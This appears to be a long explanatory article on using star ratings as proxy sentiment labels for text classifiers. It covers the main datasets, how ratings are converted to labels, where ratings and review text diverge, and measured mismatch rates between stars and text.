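# Star ratings as labels for the sentiment of text, and what their errors do to trained models

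## How star ratings came to be used as sentiment labels

Sentiment analysis estimates how positive or negative a text is. Companies use it on customer reviews, survey answers and social media posts. The usual tool is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as positive and negative hotel reviews. The classifier learns from examples, so somebody has to supply a large number of texts, each with the right answer, called a label.

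Sentiment analysis aims to measure text sentiment, which is how positive or negative a person would judge the words to be from the text alone. "The room smelled of damp and nobody picked up the phone" is negative text, even if its writer had a lovely week. If the writer also gave the hotel four stars, that rating is an author label. If a stranger reads the review without seeing the stars and marks it "negative", that mark is a reader label. The two labels can differ because the writer may have rated parts of the stay that the review doesn't mention.

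Reader labels are slow to collect because somebody must read every text. Star ratings, the scores that users give on a platform's ordinal scale (usually 1 to 5 or 1 to 10), take almost no effort to collect. Millions exist, and each comes from the person who wrote the text. Researchers therefore used them as a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for the one they wanted the model to learn. An economist does the same when using a household's postcode in place of its unknown income.

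This way of getting labels is called distant supervision. The labels come from a signal that already exists for another reason, and no annotator reads the individual items. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015), in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, used it to label 2.9 million Chinese news articles by topic. They sorted the web domains by hand and gave every article the topic of its domain. These labels are fairly safe, since an article on a sports site is nearly always about sport. Star ratings match sentiment less closely, because they record a verdict on a product, while the label has to describe a piece of writing about it.

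### From a film newsgroup to Amazon

*Thumbs up?* (Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan, 2002), an early and influential use of ratings as sentiment labels, tested whether methods for sorting documents by topic could also sort them by opinion. The team chose film reviews from an internet newsgroup, partly because reviewers often ended with a "machine-extractable rating indicator", so nobody had to label the reviews by hand. A program extracted each rating given as stars or a number and converted it to positive, negative or neutral, and the team set the neutral reviews aside. To keep a few prolific critics from dominating, they allowed fewer than 20 reviews per author in each category. This left 752 negative and 1,301 positive reviews by 144 people, from which they drew 700 of each at random. They also deleted the ratings from the texts so that a classifier could not use them to predict the labels.

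Their best classifier agreed with the star-derived labels 82.9% of the time. Two graduate students had also listed words they expected to indicate a review's opinion, and counting those words gave 58% and 64% agreement. The comparison suggested that learning from data worked better, and the data had come without annotation costs. Pang and Lee moved to finer scales in 2005, and *New sentiment datasets available* (Pang, 2005) announced about 5,000 film reviews labeled by degree of positivity.

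*Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis* (Maas, Daly and colleagues, 2011) introduced a larger set of 50,000 reviews from the film site IMDb. The paper also found that in a 2,000-review successor to the 2002 collection, 1,299 reviews shared a film with at least one other. In the usual test splits, about half the test reviews had the same film and label as a review in the training data, so a program could do well by memorising the names of characters in poorly reviewed films. The new set allowed at most 30 reviews per film and put different films in the training and test halves.

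Four years later, the need for larger datasets came from neural networks. In *Text Understanding from Scratch*, Zhang and LeCun (2015) wrote that no open text dataset was large enough, or had good enough labels, for the networks they wanted to train, which read text one character at a time. Reviews solved the problem of size, since Amazon alone supplied 34.7 million of them, from 6.6 million users over 18 years. In the fuller version of the work, Zhang and colleagues added reviews from Yelp, a site for rating local businesses. They found that older word-counting methods remained competitive on datasets of up to several hundred thousand examples. Their networks did better only with several million examples, which would hardly have been practical to label by hand.

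Zhang and colleagues accurately described one of their Yelp tasks as predicting the number of stars the user had given. A year later, *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (2016) reused the collection and listed the same task as "Sentiment analysis" in its table of datasets. Zhang and LeCun had already used that heading for their Amazon data. Nothing in such a table reminded readers that the labels were scores for restaurants.

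All these datasets remain in circulation, but there is little evidence of how much people use them now. A blog post of January 2025, raphaelletseng's *An Experiment with Sentiment Analysis on Film Reviews*, trains classifiers on Pang and Lee's reviews, and an undated tutorial from Towards Data Science rebuilds the 2011 IMDb experiment in Python. Both are learning exercises, so they don't show how many research groups trained or tested on these datasets in 2025 and 2026.

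### How a rating becomes a label

An invented film review gives three stars out of five and reads, "The first hour dragged and I nearly switched it off. The ending had me in tears, and I have thought about my father ever since." Which sentiment label it gets, if any, depends on the rules used to convert stars into labels.

| Dataset | Negative | Left out | Positive | The 3-star review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
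| Film reviews, Pang and colleagues | low ratings, no figures printed | "neutral" | high ratings, no figures printed | probably neutral, so unused |
| IMDb, Maas and colleagues | 1–4 of 10 | 5–6 | 7–10 | about 5 or 6 of 10, so no label |
| Yelp polarity, as Zhang and colleagues printed the rule | 1–2 | 5 goes unmentioned | 3–4 | positive |
| Yelp polarity, as released | 1–2 | 3 | 4–5 | dropped |
| Amazon polarity, Zhang and LeCun | 1–2 | 3 | 4–5 | dropped |
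| Yelp and Amazon, five classes | one class per star | none | one class per star | kept as "3", if drawn |

Modern platforms store a review's score in a database field, but in 2002 a program had to find it in free text, where critics used whatever scale they liked. Skeptric's *Thumbs Up?* (2023), a blog reproduction of the 2002 experiment, found a critic in the source archive who rated a war film "a low 0" on a scale from −4 to +4. It also found a review of Woody Allen's *Celebrity* that gave three stars out of four but was labelled negative. By a simple count, that review had 17 more positive opinion words than negative ones, and the blogger judged the label plainly wrong. This is a single case, found by inspecting the word counter's worst failures, so it gives no error rate. It does show why the scale matters, since three stars is a good mark out of four but a middling one out of five.

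Any cut-off that turns star ratings into sentiment labels treats all the scores on one side of it as the same. An angry one-star review and a mildly disappointed two-star review both become "negative". Using a cut-off also means assuming that four stars mean the same thing from every reviewer, and that the text is positive when the score is high and negative when it is low.

The printed version of the Yelp rule is almost certainly wrong. Zhang and colleagues wrote that they took "stars 1 and 2 negative, and 3 and 4 positive", and *Do Convolutional Networks need to be Deep for Text Classification?* (2017) repeated the numbers. On Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets and models, the user Davidg707 checked them against the released files in *Fix definition of positive/negative*. Davidg707 matched the texts that appear in both the two-class test set and the five-class one, which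 keeps the star counts. Every matched review labelled negative had one or two stars, and every one labelled positive had four or five. The check covers only the texts that the two test sets share, but if three stars had counted as positive, some three-star reviews should have turned up among them. The Yelp data therefore follow the Amazon rule, which Zhang and LeCun had printed correctly some months before and which the Amazon dataset card on Hugging Face also gives.

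**Dropping neutral ratings.** Maas and colleagues dropped the neutral scores because earlier work had done so. Zhang and LeCun left out score 3 because they expected this to yield cleaner labels. They wrote that some three-star texts are neither clearly positive nor clearly negative, and that human raters agree on the polarity of arbitrary text only about 60% to 80% of the time. They decided against a neutral class because keeping the classes equal in size would have reduced the number of samples in each.

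The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that texts with unclear sentiment sit in the middle of the scale and that the ratings at either end are reliable. Zhang and LeCun did not test this by having people read the reviews. Dropping the three-star reviews also makes the test easier, because they are removed from the test set as well as the training set. On Amazon reviews, the lowest error that Zhang and colleagues reported was 4.93% with two classes and 40.43% with five. Part of that gap comes from the number of classes, since random guessing would give 50% error with two and 80% with five, and part comes from the difficulty of telling four stars from five. Both figures measure disagreement with the star ratings. A 5% error on the two-class set therefore means that the classifier usually matched the ratings of reviewers who did not choose three stars, but it does not establish whether the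 classifier interpreted the text correctly.

The invented review contains a complaint and a strong feeling, but a two-class model never trains on it. A review like it may still appear elsewhere in the IMDb collection, which includes 50,000 unlabelled reviews of any rating, according to the copy of its documentation in Hugging Face's *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*. The labelled files have the original score in their names, so researchers can choose a different cut-off, but the labelled part contains no reviews rated five or six.

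**Balancing the classes.** People who post reviews on Amazon mostly like what they bought. In the raw data 27.3 million reviews had four or five stars and 4.5 million had one or two, a ratio of six to one. Zhang and LeCun drew two million from each side. Without some such step a program could score 86% by answering "positive" every time. The price is a classifier that starts from even odds, as Bayes' rule makes plain:

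P(positive | text) / P(negative | text) = [P(text | positive) / P(text | negative)] × [P(positive) / P(negative)]

The last factor is 1 in the balanced set and about 6 in the raw one. A review whose wording favours neither side therefore has a 50% chance of a positive label in the balanced set and roughly an 86% chance in the raw one. Each figure is correct for its own population, and balancing assumes that the evenly split population is the one of interest. The draw also reduced the share of five-star reviews in the positive class from 76% to 64%. Zhang and LeCun had picked the same proportions of extreme and moderate scores for both classes.

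### A label without a cut-off

A rating can also enter training as a number. Maas and colleagues mapped the stars in a straight line onto the interval from 0 to 1 and treated the result as the probability that the sentiment is positive. With r stars on a scale from 1 to k, the natural version of such a map is

s = (r − 1) / (k − 1)

so that three stars out of five become 0.5. The map assumes that the steps between stars are equal, which an ordinal scale does not promise. It also gives the review about the father the same label as one that reads "It was fine, I suppose". Maas and colleagues themselves called sentiment "a complex, multi-dimensional concept" and used a single number for simplicity.

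Their method then applied the number to every word in the review. The model represents each word w as a list of numbers, φ_w, and predicts the label of the whole review from that word alone, with p(s = 1 | w) = σ(ψ·φ_w + b), where ψ and b are learned weights and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1. If "dragged" appears in a nine-star review, that counts as slight evidence that it is a positive word. Over 25,000 reviews, most of these errors average out, because "dragged" appears more often in bad reviews than in good ones, and each word's score ends up near the average polarity of the reviews that contain it. Averaging cannot remove errors that are consistently in the same direction. If reviewers habitually give five stars to texts full of complaints about delivery, the model learns to score words about late parcels as more positive.

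### From the label to generated text

A model trained on star labels can also score text written by another model, which learns to write text that scores higher. The scoring model is then called the reward model, and the model that learns from it is called the policy. For example, a reward model could grade a chatbot's draft replies for friendliness, with the chatbot as the policy. In 2019, researchers trained a text generator in this way, using a sentiment reward learned from Amazon reviews.

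Reward models are also trained on the stars that users give to a chatbot's answers, which are easy to confuse with the stars in product reviews. The chatbot user did not write the text, so the score is a reader label. It also rates the text itself, whereas an Amazon score rates the product.

With product reviews, the chain from opinion to model is longer. Someone who found a film slow but cried at the end gives it three stars. A script converts the rating into a class or a number, or discards the review. A classifier or reward model learns from the remaining reviews, and a policy learns to write text that the reward model scores highly.

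## What a star rating measures and what a text expresses

Turning a film's three stars into a label for the review takes several things for granted. Written out, the argument for treating star ratings as ground truth, meaning correct labels, has four premises:

1. The rating records the author's attitude, meaning how far the author is for or against the product.
2. The text expresses that same attitude.
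3. The attitude is the text's emotional content.
4. The scale means the same for every author.

If all four claims were true, anyone could infer the feeling in a review from its star rating. Most projects can rely on weaker assumptions. Sorting hotel reviews into positive and negative requires only that each review's rating and text are both positive or both negative, and that reviewers roughly agree on which scores are good. Using ratings to train a model to recognise grief or anger also requires attitudes and emotions to be the same thing, which is the boldest of the four claims.

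### Satisfaction, evaluation, sentiment and emotion

Satisfaction is how well an experience met a person's hopes, and evaluation is the judgement of how good the thing was. A backpacker who feared the worst may leave satisfied with a hostel she would call mediocre. Platforms don't always make clear which they want reviewers to rate. *A Sentiment Analysis of Star-rating* (Wan and Nakayama, 2022) compared the forms on Yelp and Dianping, a Chinese site for rating restaurants and other businesses. Yelp only told reviewers to "select your rating", while Dianping asked for an overall rating. On many shopping sites, one star means "very dissatisfied" and five means "very satisfied", according to *Improving the service quality of cross-border e-commerce*.

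The sentiment of a text, unlike a star rating, depends only on the words. An emotion is a feeling such as grief, joy or anger, and a review may express one about the product or about something else.

Evaluations differ in how much they rest on emotion. Rocklage, Rucker and Nordgren (2017), in *The Evaluative Lexicon 2.0*, measured this with a list of 1,541 words that human judges had scored. They distinguished valence (whether a reaction is positive or negative), extremity (how positive or negative it is) and emotionality (how much it rests on feelings rather than beliefs about the product's properties). "Wonderful" and "outstanding" both score about 4.0 out of 4.5 for extremity, but "wonderful" scores 6.98 out of 9 for emotionality and "outstanding" scores 5.92. A star rating can record valence and extremity, but not emotionality or which emotion the author felt.

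The reviews in this table are invented, to show how the four things come apart.

| Invented review | Stars | Author's evaluation | Text sentiment | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I buried my mother in March. I wept from the hospital scene to the credits, and then all the way home." | 10 of 10 | superb film | negative or unclear | grief |
| "Such a cosy café. The owner remembered our names and found a biscuit for the dog." | 3 of 5 | middling, for reasons the text omits | positive | affection |
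| "Nine days late and nobody apologised. The kettle is fine." | 1 of 5 | bad service, acceptable kettle | negative | annoyance |
| "The hinge is loose, the manual skips a step and the battery lasts two hours." | 2 of 5 | poor product | negative | hardly any |
| "Oh wonderful, another phone that dies by lunchtime." | 1 of 5 | poor product | negative, if the reader catches the sarcasm | irritation |

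The usual cut-offs would correctly label the last three reviews negative. They would label the film review positive, which fits the reviewer's opinion of the film but is doubtful as a description of the text. They would drop the café review or label it neutral.

### Whether the rating records an attitude

Authors know their own opinions better than anyone else does. A stranger who reads "It was fine" has to guess whether a guarded writer is pleased, but the writer's four-star rating shows that they are. Star ratings also help with sarcasm. A program that counts positive words would count "wonderful" in the complaint about the phone, but the one-star rating correctly marks the review as negative.

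But a rating is also public and has consequences for the seller. *Improving the service quality of cross-border e-commerce* describes buyers on AliExpress, an international shopping site, who give five stars in return for gifts and coupons and put their real experience in the comment. The study therefore used sentiment software to label its reviews from their text. *Reputation inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) reports that raters on an online marketplace felt pressure to leave "above average" scores because they did not want to harm the person they were rating. An earlier version of that work, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017), reports that raters were candid while a new feedback system was private, and that scores began to inflate once it became public.

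This kind of politeness does little harm to a polarity label when a happy buyer gives five stars instead of four. The label is wrong when an unhappy buyer gives five stars but complains in the text. Gifts and politeness both raise scores, so averaging will not remove these errors.

When a reviewer gives a kettle one star because it arrived late, the rating sincerely records their attitude to the delivery. A shopper learns nothing about the kettle from it, but "negative" is still the correct label for the text, because the text is also about the delivery. Such reviews are therefore a weaker objection to using star ratings as sentiment labels than they appear to be.

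### Whether the text expresses the same attitude

Pang and Lee (2005), in *Seeing stars*, tested how well a reader can infer a rating from the text of a review. They collected film reviews by four prolific critics and used a program to remove the explicit ratings. The two researchers were their own subjects. Each read pairs of reviews by the same critic and judged whether the first was more positive than the second, less positive, or equally positive. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. They measured the difference between ratings in notches. A notch is half a star on a four- or five-star scale, or 10 points out of 100.

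| Difference in rating | Pairs read | Correct, pooled | Reader 1 | Reader 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 notches or more | 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 notches | 41 | 83% | 77% | 100% |
| 1 notch | 67 | 69% | 65% | 90% |
| none | 20 | 55% | 47% | 80% |

When two reviews by the same critic were at least a star and a half apart, the readers always identified which had the higher rating. When the difference was half a star, they still did twice as well as chance. This is good evidence that more positive text tends to come with a higher rating. Because both reviews in a pair came from the same critic, differences in how critics use the scale could not have affected the result.

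The pilot was small, however. A reader who gets all fifty answers right could still have a true error rate of up to about 6%. Reader 2's better scores come from only 41 pairs, and the two readers saw different reviews, so we can't tell how often they would have agreed. Both readers were also specialists in sentiment, and the critics they read had each written some 900 to 1,800 reviews. A shopper's two-line review of a toaster may reveal far less about the rating that goes with it.

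Pang and Lee also found that the share of positive sentences in a review rose with its rating for all four critics. They identified these sentences with a classifier trained on 10,662 short extracts from Rotten Tomatoes, a site that collects film reviews. Each extract was labelled with the verdict of the review it came from, so the measurement is a little circular, because the classifier learned to recognise positive language from critics' verdicts. Still, a steady rise for all four critics would be hard to explain if ratings and texts had little to do with each other.

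Pang and Lee also listed three obstacles to recovering a rating from a text. A stranger may read an understated author's high praise as lukewarm. Authors are inconsistent when they choose between neighbouring scores. And sometimes the text doesn't support the rating. On this last point, they quoted the critic Dennis Schwartz, who warned that a review "might fail to take into consideration my overall impression of the film", which he hoped to capture in the grade. His grade could therefore contain information missing from his review. A reviewer can also describe ten good things about a film and then a flaw that ruins it, and counting positive and negative sentences would get that review wrong.

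The three-star café review is invented, but *Fault of Our Stars* (2026) found the same difference in visitors' reviews. Ratings captured an overall judgement, while the texts captured details of the visit. Most mismatches fit two patterns, which the study calls "Conservative Rater" and "Obligatory 5-Star", so reviewers were not simply selecting the wrong star by accident.

Dianping required its users to rate a restaurant's flavour, environment and service as well as the overall visit. *Boost Phrase-level Polarity Labelling with Review-level Sentiment Classification* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2015; not the Zhang who built the Yelp and Amazon datasets) compares these ratings across 510,551 reviews by 11,857 users. Overall ratings centred on four stars, with a mean of 3.64, while aspect ratings centred on two to three, with means of 3.15 for flavour, 2.89 for environment and 2.85 for service.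 More than half of the users gave four or five stars in at least half of their overall ratings, but fewer than 5% did so in their aspect ratings. The team concluded that users tend to "tell the truth" about the details and that the overall score may not reflect their feelings.

They conceded that diners may weigh other things in the overall score. Someone who found the room shabby and the waiter slow could still reasonably give four stars to a cheap and filling dinner. The team's figures also appear inconsistent. Three annotators labelled 1,000 of the reviews by hand and judged 67% of them positive. A rule that called a review positive when its aspect scores averaged four or more agreed with those labels 80% of the time. The published breakdown implies that about 61% of the sampled reviews passed that threshold, which does not fit with aspect scores that centre on two to three. Perhaps the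 aspect scores were numbered on a different scale at some stage, in which case part of the gap between them and the overall score is an artefact. It seems safest to keep the general point that an overall score need not match the listed aspect scores, and to put little weight on the size of the gap.

### Whether everyone uses the scale alike

To sort critics' reviews, Rotten Tomatoes had to account for differences in how they used stars. In a passage that Pang and Lee quoted, the site explained that 2.5 stars out of four was always negative from Roger Ebert or James Berardinelli, but could be positive or negative from other critics. Eric Lurio used a five-star scale so loosely that two stars could be positive. A single cut-off for all critics would mislabel some of Lurio's reviews, however carefully he wrote them.

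The best defence of star ratings as labels is that differences between critics' scales matter less when the classes are broad. Pang and Lee pooled 5,394 reviews by 496 authors and "pretended" that all the ratings fitted one universal scheme. With three classes, their best method was right 66.3% of the time, against 52.4% for always guessing the most common class. They called these results comparable to those for single critics, though they said they were not confident in the labels. If critics' scales had differed greatly, the pooled data should have been much harder to learn from.

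Adjusting for each user's average rating made the labels on the Dianping reviews agree less with the annotators. A cut-off at four stars matched the annotators on 80% of the 1,000 reviews. When Zhang and colleagues instead counted a review as positive only if its rating was at or above the user's own average, agreement fell to 62%. In their example, a user with one four-star and one five-star review has an average of 4.5, so the four-star review is labelled negative even if the user enjoyed both meals. Users may still interpret the scale differently, but the rule also assumes that they all have good and bad meals in similar proportions, and people who choose their restaurants well have a larger share of good meals.

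Whole populations may also differ in how they rate. Wan and Nakayama gathered 76,704 reviews of restaurants serving Japanese food from Yelp in the United States, 55,159 from Yelp in Japan and 88,880 from Dianping in Shanghai. Five stars was the most common rating in the American and Chinese reviews, at 41% and 54%. In the reviews from Japan, four stars was the most common, at 44%, and only 31% gave five. They then used commercial software to measure how strongly positive and negative expressions were associated with each rating.

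| Stars | Positive, Japan | Positive, US | Positive, China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 177.6 | 293.2 | 320.7 |
| 4 | 232.8 | 287.7 | 207.5 |
| 3 | 128.1 | 179.0 | 110.7 |
| 2 | 26.4 | 104.6 | 43.9 |
| 1 | 6.2 | 68.6 | 63.2 |

In Japan, positive language is most strongly associated with four stars. Wan and Nakayama suggest that Japanese diners reserve five stars for perfection and connect this with *kaizen*, the pursuit of continual improvement. They were guessing, because they did not survey diners. Other differences complicate comparisons between the countries. The Chinese reviews came from a different platform, where reviewers were asked for extra scores, and the sentiment software may work better in one language than in another. Japanese food is also ordinary in Tokyo and upmarket in Phoenix. The comparison between Japan and the United States is more trustworthy because both sets of reviews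 came from Yelp. It suggests that a model that treats five stars as more positive than four could be wrong about Japanese reviews. The difference hardly affects two-class labels, because in all three countries positive language was associated with four and five stars far more than with one and two.

Raters' standards also drift over time. In the 2017 version of their marketplace study, Filippas and colleagues attributed at least 35% to 45% of a rise in feedback scores to raters applying lower standards. In a dataset that spans many years, like the 18 years of Amazon reviews, the same score could therefore mean different things at different times, although we can't infer the size of any change from this one marketplace.

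### Whether an evaluation is an emotion

Emotional language tends to go with strong opinions. Rocklage and colleagues found a correlation of 0.47 between emotionality and extremity across the words in the lexicon. People who call something "amazing" tend to like it more than people who call it "useful", so one would expect a five-star review to contain more feeling than a three-star one.

To find out how much emotion the stars themselves carry, the team analysed about five million Amazon reviews of toys, musical gear, office materials and tools. They put three measures of each text on a common scale and predicted the rating from them:

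predicted stars = constant + 0.53 × extremity + 0.30 × valence focus + 0.04 × emotionality

Valence focus is the number of positive words minus the number of negative ones, and the other two terms compare a review's positive words with its negative words. Once the model accounted for how positive the words were and how many were positive or negative, emotionality added almost nothing. "Amazing" and "perfection" are equally extreme on the team's scores but differ widely in emotionality (6.60 against 4.27), so this result implies that swapping one for the other would barely change the expected rating.

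The small coefficient partly reflects how people write reviews. A buyer who loved a vacuum cleaner also explains that it is quiet and sturdy, and those less emotional words lower the average. When the team used only the most emotional word on each side, the coefficient rose to 0.14 overall and 0.21 for toys. Ratings therefore contain some trace of emotion, but extremity remained a much better predictor.

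The same three researchers applied the idea to commercial success in a 2021 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*. According to Kellogg Insight's *The Internet Is Awash in Positive Product Ratings* (2021), they took the first 30 user reviews on the review site Metacritic for each film released between 2005 and 2018. Of these films, 81% scored five or more out of ten. The ratings did not reliably predict box-office takings, but the emotionality of the text did, even after the team allowed for genre, budget, length and release date.

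*Want to know whether a movie or book will be a hit?* (Young, 2021) describes the other three studies. For books on Amazon, star ratings predicted sales in only some genres, while emotionality predicted them across 93 genres. In a study of 187,206 tweets about Super Bowl advertisements, companies whose adverts drew more emotional reactions gained more Facebook followers over the next two weeks, but a newspaper's ratings of the adverts did not predict this growth. For Chicago restaurants, star ratings predicted table reservations, and adding emotionality improved the prediction.

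In the film study, Young reports that neither the stars nor the positivity of the text predicted takings, as one would expect if both measure evaluation and takings depend more on how a film makes people feel. The research compared averages for whole products with their later success, and did not test whether the rating on any single review was the right label for it. These findings therefore support the distinction between evaluation and emotion, but they are not evidence against using stars to label polarity.

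The lexicon measures how emotional a word is, but not which emotion it conveys. There is only weak evidence on how ratings relate to specific emotions. *PyPlutchik*, a paper about software for drawing emotion charts, plotted average scores for Amazon reviews of office products and found less fear, anger and disgust at higher ratings. The scores came from matching words against a list, and the paper disclaims any scientific accuracy for the example. If the chart is accurate, a low rating is weak evidence of unpleasant feelings in general, but it does not help distinguish an angry review from a frightened one, because anger and fear both decrease as ratings rise.

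### What stars can label

A model that learns to predict ratings from text can at best learn the average rating that goes with each text. With x for the text and r for the rating, its ideal output is

f(x) = E[r | x]

where E[r | x] is the rating one would expect from the author of x. Two texts with the same expected rating get the same output, whatever else separates them. If the calm list of faults and a furious rant both average a star and a half, the output cannot tell them apart, and more star ratings won't help. A project that needs to know which emotion a text expresses needs labels that name emotions.

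A rating's distance from three stars is an imperfect measure of how strongly the writer feels. It works for a rant and a rave, which Pang and Lee pointed out are equally strong. But they also mentioned a referee who is very confident that a conference paper is mediocre, and whose strong opinion therefore comes with a middling score. A calm list of faults shows the opposite mismatch, with a low score and little feeling.

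A single star rating doesn't show mixed feelings, and it may not weigh the good and the bad equally. In three studies covering about 7,700 expressions of attitude, Rocklage and Fazio found that when people saw both good and bad in something, their overall judgement tended to follow the side that rested more on emotion. A five-star review can therefore contain a real complaint that its author felt less strongly about.

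Star ratings indicate polarity well. Readers in Pang and Lee's pilot could detect clear differences in rating, and differences between critics or countries mostly affect the middle of the scale and the choice between four stars and five. Rocklage and colleagues built their lexicon to measure what ratings leave out, but even they used stars to check polarity. They kept a word only if it appeared more often in reviews whose ratings matched the polarity that human judges had given it. A researcher who knows who wrote each review can also rank reviews by the same author, as long as the ratings are at least a full star apart.

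*What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026) first checked a sentiment classifier by comparing its output with star ratings on 17,012 app reviews, noting that a five-star review may contain a complaint. Two people then labelled 300 of the reviews from the text alone. The study treats the classifier's agreement with the stars as a lower bound on its performance. That is plausible, because the classifier was trained on Twitter posts, not star ratings, so its training would not have taught it to reproduce the stars' errors.

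## How often stars and text disagree

Stars usually indicate polarity, but not always. To find out how many labels in a dataset are wrong, researchers have the texts judged without the stars and count the rating-text mismatches, which are reviews whose stars imply a different sentiment from the one the text expresses. Some researchers have used human readers to judge the texts, and others have used a classifier.

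How often stars and text disagree depends heavily on how finely a study divides the rating scale. Suppose a user gives an app five stars and a reader of the review guesses four. That is a mismatch if each star rating is its own class, but not if four and five stars both count as positive. The rates below range from about 3% to about 40%, and much of that spread comes from the number of classes.

### Readers who can't see the stars

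Borgholt, Simonsen and Hovy (2015), in *The Rating Game*, collected 2,000 IMDb reviews, ten from each of 200 users, and removed those that mentioned their own rating. They paid 171 people on CrowdFlower, a site for small online tasks, to score the texts from 1 (negative) to 10 (positive), with five people reading each review. The final collection contained 1,629 reviews. Three trained readers (two of the researchers and a student) also scored 317 of them.

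On that subset, the average of the five crowd scores differed from the author's rating by 0.96 points on average. About 80% of the averages were within a point of the author's rating, and slightly more than 5% were off by three points or more.

That last figure also limits how often readers could have reversed a review's polarity. Under the usual IMDb rule, positive means 7 or more and negative means 4 or less, so a reader's rating must differ from the author's by at least three points to produce the opposite label. Opposite labels therefore made up at most about 5% of the subset. The true share is probably lower, because a reader who gives 7 to a ten-star review is also three points off but still labels it positive.

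Two features of the design could have distorted the result. CrowdFlower workers had to pass test questions, which counted an answer as correct if it fell within two points of the author's rating, and the team removed anyone who scored below 70%. This screened out some careless readers, but also anyone who honestly and consistently read reviews differently from their authors, so it may have inflated agreement. The two-point margin also gave workers a reason to avoid extreme ratings, since someone who thought a review could be anything from a 6 to a 10 could guess 8 and be sure of passing. Authors used the ends of the scale much more than readers did, so some of the gap may reflect the readers' caution.

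A more basic objection is that the comparison might favour readers, because averaging five people's scores partly cancels out their mistakes, while the author supplies only one score. The average errors for single readers help to test this.

| Scores compared | Crowd readers | Trained readers |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all the readers, and the author | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| One reader and the author | 1.15 | 1.05 |
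| One reader and another of the same kind | 1.13 | 0.75 |

One crowd reader's rating differed from another's about as much as from the author's, so replacing the author's stars with one crowd reader's quick judgment would gain little. Trained readers, however, agreed with one another much better than with authors. This may be because the authors' ratings reflected something missing from the texts, but two of the trained readers had designed the study together and may have agreed because they shared habits.

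It is also possible to estimate what would be left if the averaging were perfect. Let R be the variance of one reader's own errors and A the remaining squared gap between readers and author. If readers err independently, then

(error of one reader)² = A + R

(error of an average of n readers)² = A + R/n

where "error" means root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight. Borgholt and colleagues reported 1.61 for one crowd reader and 1.31 for the average of five, which gives A ≈ 1.50. For trained readers the figures were 1.44 for one and 1.30 for three, which also gives A ≈ 1.50. Even an unlimited panel would then miss the author by about 1.22 points, only slightly less than five readers did. Averaging therefore hides some disagreement, but readers' random mistakes cannot explain most of what remains. Habits that all readers share, such as avoiding 1s and 10s, would not average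 out and could explain part of it.

The objection applies more strongly to the team's other result. They trained a simple regression model to predict ratings from the words in all 1,629 reviews. Its average error was 1.66 when trained and tested on authors' ratings, and 1.31 when trained and tested on the crowd's averages. But the crowd's averages were easier to predict because they varied less. Always guessing the mean gave an error of 2.15 for authors' ratings and 1.85 for the crowd's averages.

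When the team selected reviews so that both sets of scores had the same distribution, the gap shrank to 1.52 against 1.34. This selection controls for the spread of the scores but not for the averaging, since an average of five opinions is smoother than a single one. A fairer test would be to train one model on a single reader's scores and another on the author's.

They also trained a model on the crowd's averages and tested it on authors' ratings. Its error was 1.60, slightly lower than the 1.66 of the model trained on authors' ratings. This is the more interesting comparison because both models had to predict authors' ratings, but the team reported no significance test for the difference. The result fits their conclusion that author ratings are "not optimal" labels. Because the crowd labels were averages, it doesn't show that a single reader's rating is better than the author's for a project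 that can afford only one label per text.

### The same test on app reviews

In *Fault in your stars*, Aralikatte, Gantayat and colleagues (2017) re-rated 8,600 reviews of ten popular Android apps, including Facebook, Gmail and Angry Birds. Three annotators gave each review one to five stars without seeing the user's rating. The team used the score that at least two annotators gave, or the average if all three differed. Agreement between annotators was substantial, with a kappa of 0.7, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

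The team reported that about 20% of ratings were inconsistent with the text when the star scale was divided into three classes. Their table comparing users' stars with annotators' stars also gives the rates for other ways of dividing the scale.

| What counts as disagreement | Reviews | Share of 8,600 |
|---|---|---|
| Any difference in stars | 3,369 | 39% |
| A different class out of negative (1–2), neutral (3) and positive (4–5) | 1,740 | 20% |
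| Opposite polarity, one side positive and the other negative | 487 | 5.7% |

The 39% is not a good estimate of how many users gave the wrong rating, because the annotators followed a rule that users had never agreed to. Their guidelines reserved five stars for texts without any complaint or request, so "Great app! Wish we could delete all mails with one click" had to get four. Of the 3,369 differences, 948 were between four and five stars, and another 681 were between one and two.

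The middle of the scale was much less reliable than the ends. Annotators gave three stars to only about 39% of the reviews that users had given three stars. This supports the common practice of dropping three-star reviews, but some texts with unclear sentiment remain. Among the roughly 7,600 reviews with other ratings, annotators assigned the opposite polarity to 6.4% and judged a further 8% neutral. In a two-class dataset built from these reviews, about 15% of the labels would not match the annotators' judgments, though fewer than half of those would be reversed.

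Some of the reversals were clear. One user wrote "Crashing all the time" but gave five stars, and another called Instagram the best in the world but gave one star. In the team's survey, 65% of app users said they never updated their rating when they updated their review, which would explain some of the five-star complaints.

### Classifiers as readers

The app annotators read only about three reviews a minute, so studies of larger collections usually use a classifier instead of human readers.

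In *A study on text-score disagreement in online reviews* (2017), Fazzolari, Cozza and colleagues trained a classifier on 4,000 Booking.com reviews of London hotels. The reviews had scores above 8 or below 4 out of 10, and the researchers checked by hand that the text matched the score. On similar reviews, the classifier was 97% accurate. They then applied it to 164,300 TripAdvisor reviews of hotels in five cities, excluding three-star reviews. Its labels didn't match the star ratings for 9,744 of them, or 5.9%.

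| Stars | Reviews | Classifier disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84,245 | 3.0% |
| 4 | 64,790 | 8.5% |
| 2 | 8,788 | 17.3% |
| 1 | 6,477 | 4.4% |

Disagreement was therefore concentrated in two-star and four-star reviews. Fazzolari and colleagues concluded that these texts mostly mixed praise and criticism, and that the mismatch "should not be intended as an inconsistency" between text and score.

Some of the printed examples suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the classifier made mistakes. It called one review positive that has one star and begins "Incompetent front desk staff. Overpriced breakfast." The one-star label is right. The review goes on to complain about the lift and the furniture, and ends by admitting that the location is good.

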